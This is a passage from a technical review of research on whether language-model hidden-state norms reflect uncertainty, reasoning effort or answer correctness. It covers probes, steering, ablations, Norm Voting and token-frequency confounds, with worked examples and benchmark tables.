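| Qwen3-1.7B | 567 | 303 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 137 | 68 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 10 | 0.57 |

Gemma has by far the longest hidden-state vectors and is the least certain, but Llama has the shortest and is the second least certain. Adeseye and colleagues attribute the differences in length to architecture, such as the type of normalisation, and conclude that the norm reflects "representational energy rather than confidence".

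Raw norms can't be compared across models. A norm of 500 would be unusually small for Gemma and almost forty times the average for Llama, so a threshold tuned on one is useless on the other. But four averages, one per model, don't support a conclusion about confidence, because they can't show whether longer vectors go with more or less certainty within any one model.

They do suggest that the change between consecutive hidden states rises with entropy, and they describe DeepSeek as having both the smallest change and the lowest entropy, but in their figures Llama has the smallest change. The pattern also depends on the scale of the vectors. Relative to average norm, Gemma has the smallest change from one token to the next, at 25 per cent compared with Llama's 74 per cent, even though Gemma has the highest entropy.

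### How much do norms vary?

For a norm to reveal anything about an input, it has to differ between inputs. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much it does in seven models, using ten collections of text that range from news to code. They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. These are the figures three quarters of the way through each model, in per cent:

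| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0 | 365 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 126 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 140 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8 | 150 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7 | 221 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2 | 479 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7 | 100 | 21.1 |

The very large figures for all prompt tokens come largely from the start of the text, where the first token in Llama and Qwen models can have a norm far above the rest. If 99 tokens have a norm of 10 and the first has a norm of 500, the coefficient of variation is about 330 per cent. A study that pools every token would mostly measure the effect of including the first one.

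At the last prompt token, norms in the Llama and Qwen models vary by only 6 to 9 per cent. Aparin and Gaintseva found even less variation after the final layer. Gemma is the exception, and they suspect the cause is its architecture, which also rescales each sublayer's output.

Some of this uniformity may come from the choice of token. The last token of a prompt is often a question mark or some other fixed ending, so its hidden state starts from a similar point in each prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, variation was about 5 to 6 per cent for three sets of questions and about 13 per cent for web pages and news articles, which can end anywhere. Variation for code was 5.8 per cent, which fits this explanation less neatly.

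Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, gives a mathematical reason to expect norms to vary little. If a vector has d independent entries, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared length has mean d and variance 2d. Its length is then close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is:

length ≈ √d ± 0.7

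coefficient of variation ≈ 1 / √(2d)

With 4,096 entries, the length is about 64 and varies by 1.1 per cent. Almost all such vectors have nearly the same length, so they can differ noticeably only in direction. Guda reports that norms concentrate in this way across eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and argues that direction has to encode nearly everything a model computes.

The measured variation is much larger than the formula predicts, though. The norm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varies by 8 per cent, about seven times as much as it would with 4,096 independent entries and about what one would expect from only 80. The entries of a real hidden state are correlated, and a few can be far larger than the rest, so the theory explains why norms vary little but does not show that the remaining variation is noise.

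A quantity with a small spread can still carry a lot of information. Healthy body temperature varies by about 1 per cent in degrees Celsius, but a thermometer can detect a fever because a fever raises the temperature by several times that amount. Similarly, how well the norm tracks uncertainty depends on how far apart the norms of certain and uncertain predictions are, compared with how much they vary within each group. The coefficient of variation combines these two differences, so it can't distinguish them.

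Aparin and Gaintseva's study and the one by Adeseye and colleagues both include Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its norms vary by about 15 per cent across generated tokens, while its output entropy ranges from 0 to 3.7, with a tenth of tokens above 1.6. The small variation in norm limits how much of the relation with entropy could come from the final rescaling. As in the small Qwen3 model mentioned earlier, the rescaling can have little effect, because a state 15 per cent longer would shrink the logits by at most 13 per cent.

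Differences in norm of this size therefore can't cause most of the differences in entropy between tokens. If the norm ranks tokens by entropy as well as Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest, some common factor must change both the norm and the direction of the state. The norm would then correlate with uncertainty without being its main cause, and the correlation could disappear in a different kind of text.

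### Probes that use only the length

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested directly what information the norm carries. They used linear probes on the whole hidden state, on the state scaled to length 1 (which keeps only its direction), and on the norm alone. The probes were trained to predict whether an answer was truthful (TruthfulQA), whether a sentence or film review was positive (SST-2 and IMDB), and whether a comment was toxic (CivilComments).

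In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the probe on the hidden state's direction alone scored within one percentage point of the probe on the whole state. On SST-2, for example, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 per cent with the norm and 92.4 per cent without it. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45 and 58 per cent, where guessing gives about 50.

Gemma's norms vary by more than 50 per cent, which gave a probe plenty of variation to use, but its norm-only probes still scored between 47 and 52 per cent. The small spread of norms in the other models therefore can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, and the norm had little to do with these labels.

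These labels don't measure the model's confidence, however. A model can be sure that a false statement is false, or unsure whether a plainly positive review will end with "great" or "wonderful", so a norm that tracked next-token entropy perfectly could still be useless for predicting sentiment. TruthfulQA's labels come closest to correctness, and norm-only probes scored above 50 per cent on them in all seven models, but averaged only 54. That is too low to be useful, and the labels mark whether a supplied answer is true, not how confident the model is in its own answer.

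A linear probe on a single number is also limited to choosing a cut-off, so it would miss a pattern where very long and very short vectors share a label. Training the same three probes to predict whether output entropy is high or low would be a far more relevant test.

The study includes one experiment on next-token prediction. Aparin and Gaintseva used steering, which pushes hidden states towards a chosen direction to change a model's behaviour, such as making its text more positive. They fixed the direction of the steered state and varied only its length, from 10 per cent shorter to 20 per cent longer. They measured the damage by dividing the steered model's perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, by that of the unsteered model.

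After weak steering, which left the state at a cosine of 0.1 with the chosen direction, the state's length hardly affected perplexity. Perplexity was 1.10 times its normal value at the original length and 1.12 times when the state was 20 per cent longer. After strong steering, with a cosine of 0.7, it was 152 times normal at the original length and 84 times when the state was 20 per cent longer. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that a longer state leaves more room for other information when the steered concept takes up most of the state.

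In the weak setting, the only one that resembles ordinary use, lengthening the state by 20 per cent barely affected predictions. An increase of that size is more than one standard deviation of the norm across generated tokens in five of the seven models. The result fits the view that a model makes little use of the length of its middle and late states, though that length could still be informative to an observer.

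### Signals from direction

Guda split each hidden state into a small part closely related to the model's prediction and a remainder covering over 99 per cent of the dimensions, then compared the effects of changing the remainder's length and direction. The test used 40 prompts with one-word answers and ten instruction-tuned models, and made the changes about an eighth of the way through the layers. Halving the remainder's length changed the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.047. Randomly shuffling its entries and flipping their signs, which preserves its length, produced a KL divergence of 2.846, about 60 times as much.

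The comparison overstates the importance of direction. A shuffled vector is roughly perpendicular to the original, so shuffling moves the state nearly three times as far as halving does. Vardhan and Teja matched the distances and still found that rotation usually did more damage than changing the norm.

If direction carries most of what matters, then signals based on direction should predict uncertainty better than the norm. The evidence for that is modest. Curvature is one such signal. King and colleagues subtract each hidden state from the next to get the steps between tokens, then take the angle between successive steps:

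step_k = h_(k+1) − h_k

curvature_k = angle between step_k and step_(k+1)

If three consecutive tokens have states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the two steps between states point in the same direction and the curvature is 0 degrees. If the third state is (1, 1) instead, the path turns by 90 degrees. Multiplying all the states by 10 changes neither angle, so curvature does not depend on the overall scale that makes raw norms impossible to compare across models.

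Higher curvature was associated with higher entropy, and King and colleagues tested whether the relation was causal. They applied 300 small perturbations per token to the hidden state in a middle layer, changing one token at a time, and compared the resulting changes in curvature and entropy. Curvature and entropy changed together when the perturbations followed the directions in which the text's hidden states had been moving. Perturbations in random directions, or in the directions where hidden states vary most across the data, showed no reliable link between the two, even when they changed the curvature.

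Small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch with a penalty on curvature had slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones on all three test sets, with about the same loss. Reversing the penalty raised entropy on two of the three. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the effects were small, and curvature on its own explains only about 2 per cent of the variance in entropy.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls calibration. They grouped answers with similar probabilities and measured the calibration error in each group. If a model gives about 80 per cent probability to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, that group has an error of 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average over the groups, weighted by size, and the maximum calibration error is the largest group error.

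They first traced how calibration changes across layers on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. In Phi-2, a 32-layer model, accuracy on the humanities questions stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing until about layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. The calibration error rose until about layer 28 and then fell until the last layer, so the model's confidence was still changing after its accuracy had levelled off.

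The layer at which a norm is measured therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues used the last quarter of their models' layers, and in Phi-2 that range covers both the rise and the fall. If their models behave the same way, a norm measured at the start of that range is taken before later layers correct the state's certainty.

Joshi and colleagues then found a direction along which small changes to the hidden state lowered both calibration errors without reducing accuracy. They say this only weakly suggests that part of the residual stream is dedicated to calibration. The improvement could also come from a change in the hidden state's length. Moving a vector in almost any direction changes its length, and moving it in directions that the unembedding ignores would change the model's certainty through the final rescaling, as an entropy neuron does.

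The strongest competitor to all these signals is the model's softmax output. For next-token certainty, the softmax probabilities are the quantity that the norm is supposed to approximate, and they come at the end of the same forward pass. A norm from layer 24 of a 32-layer model would save at most eight layers of computation, and a norm from the last layer would save only the unembedding step. A norm from the middle layers would save more, but King and colleagues found length to be a weaker predictor than curvature there.

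A signal from inside the model could be more useful for predicting correctness than for predicting uncertainty about the next token, because a model can be certain and wrong. Cheang and colleagues' probe on the final hidden state detected errors about unfamiliar people better than the answer's probability did, but a trained probe can use the state's direction, which the norm doesn't measure.

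## Does a large norm mark hard reasoning or a correct answer?

When Zhang and colleagues used hidden-state norms to choose one answer out of eight, accuracy rose by a few points on most reasoning benchmarks and fell on factual questions. They interpret the norm as a measure of how hard a model is reasoning, and caution that it doesn't measure correctness. Another method, Norm Voting, is much better at finding correct answers, but it uses the output norms of single attention heads, and for many of those heads the correct answer has the smaller norm.

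### Finding reasoning features

Qwen3 models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, or they can answer directly. Zhang and colleagues generated both kinds of response to the same prompts and trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states. An autoencoder turns a hidden state h into a list of feature activations z, then rebuilds the state from them:

z = ReLU(W · h + b)

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

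ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a training penalty keeps most of the activations at zero. Each d is a direction, and its activation z is the amount of that direction in the state. For every feature, the researchers subtracted the average activation over the tokens of the direct response from the average over the tokens of the reasoned one. They called the features with the largest differences "reasoning features".

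In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the five strongest reasoning features stayed fairly weak for the first three quarters of the layers and then rose sharply. The average token norm in the reasoned responses also jumped in about the last quarter. In two Llama models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, both increases came only in the last few layers.

A feature can be classed as a reasoning feature because it responds to any systematic difference between the two responses. A written-out solution is longer and contains many connectives such as "so", "but" and "if", which were prominent among the high-norm tokens in layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. A feature that responded to these connectives would be classed as a reasoning feature even if it had no role in solving the problem.

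### What the theorem connects

The paper also proves a theorem that links reasoning features to the norm. Let h̄_think be the average hidden state over all tokens of the reasoned response, and h̄_non the average for the direct response. The theorem assumes that h̄_non contains only the basic meaning of the problem, and that h̄_think contains the same thing plus a reasoning component. If that component is perpendicular to the rest, Pythagoras gives:

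‖h̄_think‖² − ‖h̄_non‖² ≈ ‖h_reasoning‖²

The other assumptions concern the autoencoder. Its directions must have length 1 and be almost perpendicular to each other, and it must rebuild the states accurately. It must also use separate features for basic meaning and for reasoning, and the basic ones must be about equally active in both responses. Write D for the difference between the two squared norms and S for the summed differences in the reasoning features. The theorem then says, roughly:

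√D ≤ S ≤ √k · √D

k is the number of reasoning features active at once. Suppose each entry in a vector is one feature's activation, and the direct response averages (4, 0, 0) while the reasoned one averages (4, 3, 0). The norms are 4 and 5, so √D is 3, which is the activation of the single reasoning feature. If the reasoning is spread over two features, as in (4, 2.1, 2.1), the norm is still about 5, but S is 4.2.

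The researchers checked the assumptions in the last quarter of the layers of Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B. The average overlap between different autoencoder directions was 0.017, where 0 means perpendicular. The cosine between the basic and reasoning components was 0.057, and their lengths were about 186 and 117, which implies that the average state of a reasoned response is about 21 per cent longer than the basic component alone. At layer 5 the cosine was 0.31, so the theorem fits the late layers much better than the early ones. The paper gives an average error of 8.7 per cent when the autoencoder rebuilds a state, while the conference slides by Zhang and colleagues put the residual below 5 per cent.

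Even if every assumption holds, the theorem's limits are further apart than they appear. The theorem bases k on the number of features active at a single token, but S adds up averages over a whole response, and different tokens can activate different features. If all 668 reasoning features the researchers selected are active somewhere in the response, the upper limit is about 26 times the lower one.

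As noted earlier, the theorem is about the norm of an average vector, while the plots show average norms. These two quantities can move in opposite directions. If both tokens of one response have the state (5, 0), the average norm and the norm of the average are both 5. If the two tokens of another response have states (3, 6) and (3, −6), the average norm rises to 6.7 while the norm of the average falls to 3. The plots would then show more "reasoning" in the second response, while the theorem would imply less.

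The theorem also does not support interpreting a peak at one token as a reasoning step, because it compares two complete responses. It does not establish which response is correct.

### A correlation across layers

The main quantitative evidence linking the norm to the reasoning features is a Spearman correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. Zhang and colleagues computed it across layers, using each layer's norm and feature activation.

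The norm and the reasoning features both increase with depth, so a high correlation between them was likely from the start. Any two quantities that increase at every layer have a rank correlation of exactly 1 across layers, even if they have nothing else in common. Layer number would also correlate strongly with the reasoning features.

The autoencoder's arithmetic also ties the norm of a state to its feature activations. If b is small, doubling h roughly doubles every positive activation, so long states produce large activations even for features unrelated to reasoning. The post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* describes a similar correlation between the norm of the residual state and the number of active features, and proposes a training method that weakens it. Zhang and colleagues' plots divide the reasoning activations by their values in direct responses, which would remove much of this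 effect, but they don't mention this step when they describe the correlation.

A more informative test would hold the layer fixed and check whether tokens with larger norms within a response also have more active reasoning features. The paper's evidence on this is qualitative. Word clouds of high-norm tokens and of tokens with strong reasoning features partly overlap, and the researchers attribute the mismatch to the norm summing over all directions while a feature measures only one.

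They also varied the autoencoder's size, training time and sparsity, and reported that the late rise in the norm remained. That check shows little, because the choice of autoencoder doesn't change the norm of the model's hidden states.

### Two explanations that disagree

Zhang and colleagues use an idea from image classifiers to explain why reasoning would lengthen hidden states. They argue that a token that matters for a correct continuation needs a sharper separation between logits, which a longer hidden state provides. This predicts that longer states accompany more confident predictions, but in their entropy correlations, longer states accompany less certain predictions.

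Their second explanation fits the entropy result better. The loss is largest where the model gives the true next token a low probability, so hard-to-predict tokens receive the strongest corrections in training. They propose that these corrections repeatedly lengthen the hidden state. However, the gradient they write down leaves out the final rescaling, and that rescaling removes any direct pressure towards a longer state. The geometric side effect described earlier could still lengthen it, but that would need a different derivation. The researchers say the mechanism is not yet understood.

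### Shrinking the longest states

The causal evidence comes from an experiment that damages long states. In the last quarter of the layers, Zhang and colleagues multiplied any hidden state whose norm exceeded a threshold by 0.1. As a control, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Share of tokens shrunk per layer | Qwen3-14B, longest states | Qwen3-14B, random | LLaMA-8B, longest states | LLaMA-8B, random |
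|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.5% | 28.8 | 53.3 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| 1% | 11.4 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 5.6 | 37.6 | 44.0 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.2 | 25.7 |

In Qwen3-14B, shrinking the longest 1 per cent of states did far more harm than shrinking a random 1 per cent. In the Llama model, the difference was only about a point. The slides summarise the control as "Random → fine", which is true only when a small share of tokens is shrunk. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, shrinking the states of a random 5 per cent of tokens cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 96 to 61 per cent, and shrinking the longest 5 per cent cut it to 34.

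The large-norm states clearly matter for Qwen3's performance, but it is much less clear that they matter for reasoning in particular. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that could no longer reason but could still pick a letter would score about 25 per cent. A score of 11 per cent suggests that many responses contained no usable answer.

The paper's worked example supports the same conclusion. The model had to find a total sum of money from three friends' shares. Shrinking 271 randomly chosen tokens out of 2,048 filled the text with broken words and stray Chinese, but the model still reached the right answer, $120. Shrinking 91 high-norm tokens reduced the output to fragments and then a repeated symbol. The model had stopped producing coherent text, which would hurt its performance on any task.

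The longest states can be fragile for ordinary reasons. Shrinking a state of length 300 to a tenth moves it by 270, while shrinking one of length 200 moves it by 180, so the two conditions disturb the model unequally. As in the earlier toy model, shrinking a state also makes each later update count for ten times as much relative to what the state already held. If a long state had gathered more information, the model would lose more. Some of the longest states may also be the extreme ones at first tokens and delimiters, and shrinking those would hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the problem.

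A fairer control would move the hidden states of random tokens by the same distance. Running the test on ordinary text as well could show whether shrinking large-norm states hurts reasoning more than it hurts plain prediction.

### Acting on norm peaks

Zhang and colleagues then used peaks in the norm to change what the model does. A token counts as a peak if its norm is well above the others in the same response:

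norm ≥ Q3 + 1.5 · (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the norms so far. If they are 200 and 220, a norm of 250 or more counts as a peak.

One method, Adaptive Layer-wise Reasoning Recursion, feeds a peak state back through the same layer, up to a few times, before passing it on. Another, Endogenous Reasoning State Steering, stores earlier high-norm states and adds to the current state whichever stored state is most similar to it in direction. In the paper's main text, this happens at a new peak, but in the pseudocode it happens after a run of states with unusually low norms. The third method, ℓ2-guided Response Selection, does not intervene in the model's computation and uses the norm to rank several finished responses.

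All three improved Qwen3-4B on reasoning benchmarks and made it worse on questions that mostly need a fact (accuracy in per cent):

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Re-running layers | Steering | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 60.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 67.9 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
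| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 28.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 68.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 44.3 |

The researchers report an average gain of 4.5 per cent across the reasoning benchmarks and 9.1 per cent on the hardest ones. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60 to 70 counts as 16.7 per cent. Each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so ten points equal three problems. The researchers averaged each score over eight runs and report a standard deviation under five points on AIME, so the gains of three or four points there are weak evidence. The gains on MMLU-Pro are more convincing because that benchmark is much larger and its standard deviation was below half a point.

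A norm value means little out of context. With a fixed threshold, the mean norm on MMLU-Pro, instead of an adaptive one, the re-running method's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70.0 to 23.3 per cent, far below that of the unmodified model. GPQA accuracy halved, while GSM8K accuracy hardly changed. The fixed threshold apparently triggered constant re-running on hard problems but not on easy ones. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the adaptive threshold was set too low or a layer was re-run eight times.

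If re-running a layer at norm peaks helps, that is some evidence that peaks are useful places to intervene. The ablations vary the threshold and the number of repeats but do not re-run layers at random tokens, so part of the gain could come from the extra computation. The steering experiments have better comparisons. On AIME 2024, steering by output entropy or by log-probability left Qwen3-4B at 56.7 per cent, below its unmodified score. Steering by the autoencoder's features reached 65.0 per cent, close to the 66.7 per cent from steering by the norm.

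Zhang and colleagues suggest that the losses on factual questions come from overthinking. A model pushed to deliberate may try to derive a fact that it should recall.

### Choosing among eight answers

Response selection is the most direct test of whether a larger norm marks a correct answer, because it doesn't alter the hidden states. For each question, Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses and kept the one with the highest score. On MMLU-Pro, the selected responses were 1.5 to 4.7 points more accurate than the average of the eight, which is what picking at random would give, in all seven models.

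The paper defines the score in three ways. The main text adds up the norms of all output tokens over the last two-thirds of the layers. An appendix adds up the heights of norm peaks in the last third of the tokens, using only the deepest quarter of the layers. The ablation study gives the default as the number of peaks divided by the number of tokens.

A sum of norms favours long answers because a norm is never negative, so a response of 2,000 tokens would nearly always score higher than one of 1,000. The normalised count removes that advantage by dividing by the number of tokens. On Qwen3-4B the two scores did about equally well. Both reached 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, and on MMLU-Pro the sum reached 72.1 per cent and the normalised count 71.4 per cent. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, although the rate of peaks could still vary with length.

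The paper also compares selecting answers by norm with DeepConf, which weighs sampled answers by the probabilities the model gave their tokens. On Qwen3-4B the norm did better on AIME 2024, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but DeepConf did better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by up to 2.6 points. On the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama the two tied on AIME 2024, and DeepConf did better on BBH by up to 6.5 points.

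The strength of this baseline is unclear. The weighted version of DeepConf scored 61.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-4B, almost seven points below an average single answer, which is strange for a method that combines several answers. The unmodified Llama scores 39.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro in this comparison but 59.3 per cent elsewhere in the paper. The comparison also leaves out a plain majority vote over the eight answers, the alternative that needs the least compute.

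On NQ-Open, selection lowered Qwen3-4B's score by two points and the Llama's by about one, so the responses with the strongest norm signal were slightly worse than average. The norm signal can therefore favour correct answers on one kind of question and incorrect answers on another. Combining steering with selection lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 to 50.0 per cent, below the unmodified model's, probably because steering changed the norms that selection relies on.

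### Hard problems and long responses

If the norm tracks reasoning effort, harder problems should produce larger norms. Zhang and colleagues compared six benchmarks on Qwen3-8B and found the largest total norms per response on AIME and GPQA, the two hardest. They attribute much of this to length, because harder problems lead to longer responses, which increase the total. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's depends less on length, and it was also highest on AIME and GPQA and lowest on the two school maths sets.

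That ratio is the paper's best evidence that difficulty itself is associated with larger norms, but it isn't conclusive because the six benchmarks also differ in subject and format. Norm peaks were rare but large on school maths and frequent but smaller on knowledge questions, so the number of peaks partly reflects the type of task.

Correcting for response length can reverse an effect. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) measures how direct a path hidden states take from token to token, defined as the distance between the first and last states divided by the total distance travelled. Longer paths are less direct almost automatically. In the raw data, harder problems had less direct paths. After the researchers removed the part that response length predicted, harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics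 and logic. Directness isn't a norm, but the total norm of a response depends on length at least as strongly.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested whether a related signal tracks correctness. They measured how much a layer's state changed from one generated token to the next, ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖, and averaged this over the response, giving more weight to the layers that were changing the state most. Like the norm, this measure doubles if all the states double in length, but it also depends on how much their direction changes.

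In five reasoning models, correct answers generally had larger changes than wrong ones, most clearly on maths and science. The gap was weak in models without reasoning training and on the less technical subjects in MMLU-Pro, a pattern similar to the split between AIME and NQ-Open. Token count also predicted correctness well, because correct responses tended to be shorter. But among responses of similar length, the size of the change still separated Qwen3-4B's right answers from its wrong ones on 500 maths problems.

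Shorter correct responses need not contradict Zhang and colleagues' result for summed norms, which favour long answers. A comparison across problems mixes easy questions with hard ones, whereas selection compares eight answers to the same question.

### Voting with attention heads

Ho, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NoVo*, introduced Norm Voting for multiple-choice questions. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. Its output for a token is a weighted average of vectors from that token and the earlier ones:

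c_t = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_t v_t

The weights a add up to 1, and each v comes from a rescaled hidden state. For each answer option, the method appends the option to the question, runs the model once and records the norm of every head's output at the last token. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so each option yields 1,024 norms.

Most heads are useless for this purpose, so the method first tests them on 30 random questions with known answers. It measures each head's accuracy under two rules, always choosing the option with the largest norm and always choosing the one with the smallest. The method keeps each head's better rule, discards heads whose accuracy is below the 85th percentile and takes a majority vote among the rest. Suppose three selected heads give options A and B norms of (1.2, 0.9), (0.7, 1.1) and (2.0, 2.4), and their rules are to choose the largest, smallest and largest norm.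 The votes are A, A and B, so the answer is A.

On TruthfulQA, Norm Voting raised accuracy from 53.9 to 78.1 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 28.5 to 69.2 per cent for Llama2-7B, compared with choosing the option the model gives the highest probability. Ho and colleagues took the 30 calibration questions from a different dataset of easy science questions. Over 200 repeated draws of the calibration questions, the results had a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

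Gains were less consistent on other tests. Mistral's score rose from 31.5 to 66.1 per cent on QASC, a science test, but fell from 75.3 to 63.4 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. The probability baseline is also weak on some of these tests. Compared with PriDe, which corrects a model's bias towards particular option letters, the method scored between two points lower and about four points higher on three benchmarks.

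To test whether larger or smaller norms work better, Ho and colleagues made every head follow the same rule. On TruthfulQA, Mistral scored 72.6 per cent when every head chose the largest norm and 76.7 per cent when every head chose the smallest. On QASC, the largest norm did better, scoring 67.9 per cent against 53.7 per cent. The relation between norm and truth therefore differs from head to head, and labelled examples are needed to determine its sign.

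The norm of a head's output also differs from the hidden-state norm. In Mistral, a head's output has 128 entries and comes from one layer, while the hidden state has 4,096 entries and accumulates the outputs of earlier layers. The norm of a head's output depends partly on how concentrated the attention is. A head that attends only to a vector (3, 4) outputs a vector of length 5, while one that divides its attention equally between (3, 4) and (3, −4) outputs (3, 0), of length 3.

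Ho and colleagues ran the same voting procedure on other vectors in Mistral, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Norm used for voting | TruthfulQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each attention head | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| Query vectors | 71.6 | 50.5 |
| Value vectors | 64.4 | 57.3 |
| Attention output after merging the heads | 60.5 | 47.5 |
| MLP vectors (two kinds) | 47.3 and 48.1 | 38.8 and 50.7 |

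Merging the heads lost much of the signal, which Ho and colleagues attribute to mixing informative heads with uninformative ones. The residual stream mixes far more, since it sums every layer's merged head outputs and MLP updates. This fits the earlier probe results, in which the norm of the whole hidden state predicted TruthfulQA labels only slightly better than chance. Norm Voting has another advantage over such a probe: it compares options for the same question, so it is unaffected by differences in norm between questions.

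The heads also respond to things other than truth. Some of them attend mainly to full stops and the ends of sentences. Removing the final full stop cut accuracy by 25 points on TruthfulQA and 35 on QASC, but made no difference on three other datasets.

Because the votes are relative, the method needs several candidate answers and cannot score a single free-form response. It also needs calibration questions similar to the task. On HellaSwag, heads selected using HellaSwag questions scored 70.1 per cent, while heads selected using a yes-or-no common-sense test scored 41.9 per cent.

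## How much of the signal is word frequency?

Word frequency alone could produce a correlation between hidden-state norm and next-token entropy as strong as the one Zhang and colleagues found. Common and rare tokens have vectors of different lengths, and they differ in how easily a model predicts them and what follows them. Zhang and colleagues don't adjust for frequency, so it isn't clear how much of their correlation comes from it. But frequency also carries information about confidence, because models fall back on common words when they are unsure.

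### The token read and the token predicted

Each hidden state involves two tokens, the one the model has just read and the one it should predict next. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", these are "of" and "Honolulu". The frequency of "of" can affect the state because the state begins as the embedding of "of". The frequency of "Honolulu" matters at the output, where the unembedding turns the state into logits.

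Common tokens are easier to predict even for a model that ignores context. If a model always assigned each token a probability equal to its share of all text, its loss would be 4.3 bits on a token that makes up 5 per cent of text and 19.9 bits on one that makes up a millionth. However, the next token can be harder to predict after a common token than after a rare one. Thousands of words can follow "the", but a rare fragment such as "Hono" almost always continues the same way.

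Suppose the states at "the" have an average norm of 100 and an average next-token entropy of 6 bits, while the states at fragments like "Hono" have an average norm of 90 and an average entropy of 1 bit. Within each group, norm and entropy vary independently, with standard deviations of 5 for norm and 1 bit for entropy, so the norm doesn't help predict certainty. But if we pool equal numbers of states from both groups, the Pearson correlation between norm and entropy is 0.66, near the top of the range of rank correlations that Zhang and colleagues report (0.52 to 0.67). In this example the norm does carry information about certainty, but the word alone provides the same information.

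### Common tokens start out shorter

The clearest evidence that frequency affects length comes from input embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency in a large web corpus and the variance of the entries in its embedding. Variance is the squared length of the vector after subtracting its mean, divided by the number of entries, so rarer tokens tend to have longer embeddings by this measure. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern in the norm itself. It also tracks embeddings during the training of Pythia-410M, where the five most frequent tokens stayed in a much smaller region than the five least frequent.

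LayerNorm evens out the lengths of the embeddings but doesn't remove the information about frequency. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* examines a part of the attention score that acts as a fixed bias towards attending to particular tokens. This bias correlated with token frequency at −0.68 in one attention head and −0.31 in another. An embedding's direction therefore still reflects how common the token is, and later layers can respond to that direction with larger or smaller updates.

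The tendency of common tokens to have shorter embeddings doesn't easily explain the norm gap that Cheang and colleagues found at people's names. If famous names contain more common tokens, their embeddings should be shorter, but the hidden states at familiar names were about 5 per cent longer in the middle layers. Galeone and colleagues found shorter embeddings for invented entities, possibly because tokenizers split made-up names into short, common pieces.

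The direction of the frequency effect may also depend on the layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes 2022 research that found a high correlation between how often a token occurs in training and the size of the outlier dimensions in its representations. Outlier dimensions are entries far larger than the rest, and a few of them can supply most of a vector's squared length. If common tokens have larger outliers, their hidden states could be longer than those of rare tokens, even though their embeddings are shorter.

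### How long the effect lasts

Older research on three models that use context on both sides of a word (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) suggests that the influence of frequency weakens with depth. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, ran each model on 1,000 ordinary English sentences and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the hidden states at each layer. They then scored new tokens by their surprisal G, which is minus the log-likelihood of the token's hidden state under that distribution. It is related to a distance d:

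d² = 2G − D · log 2π − log |Σ|

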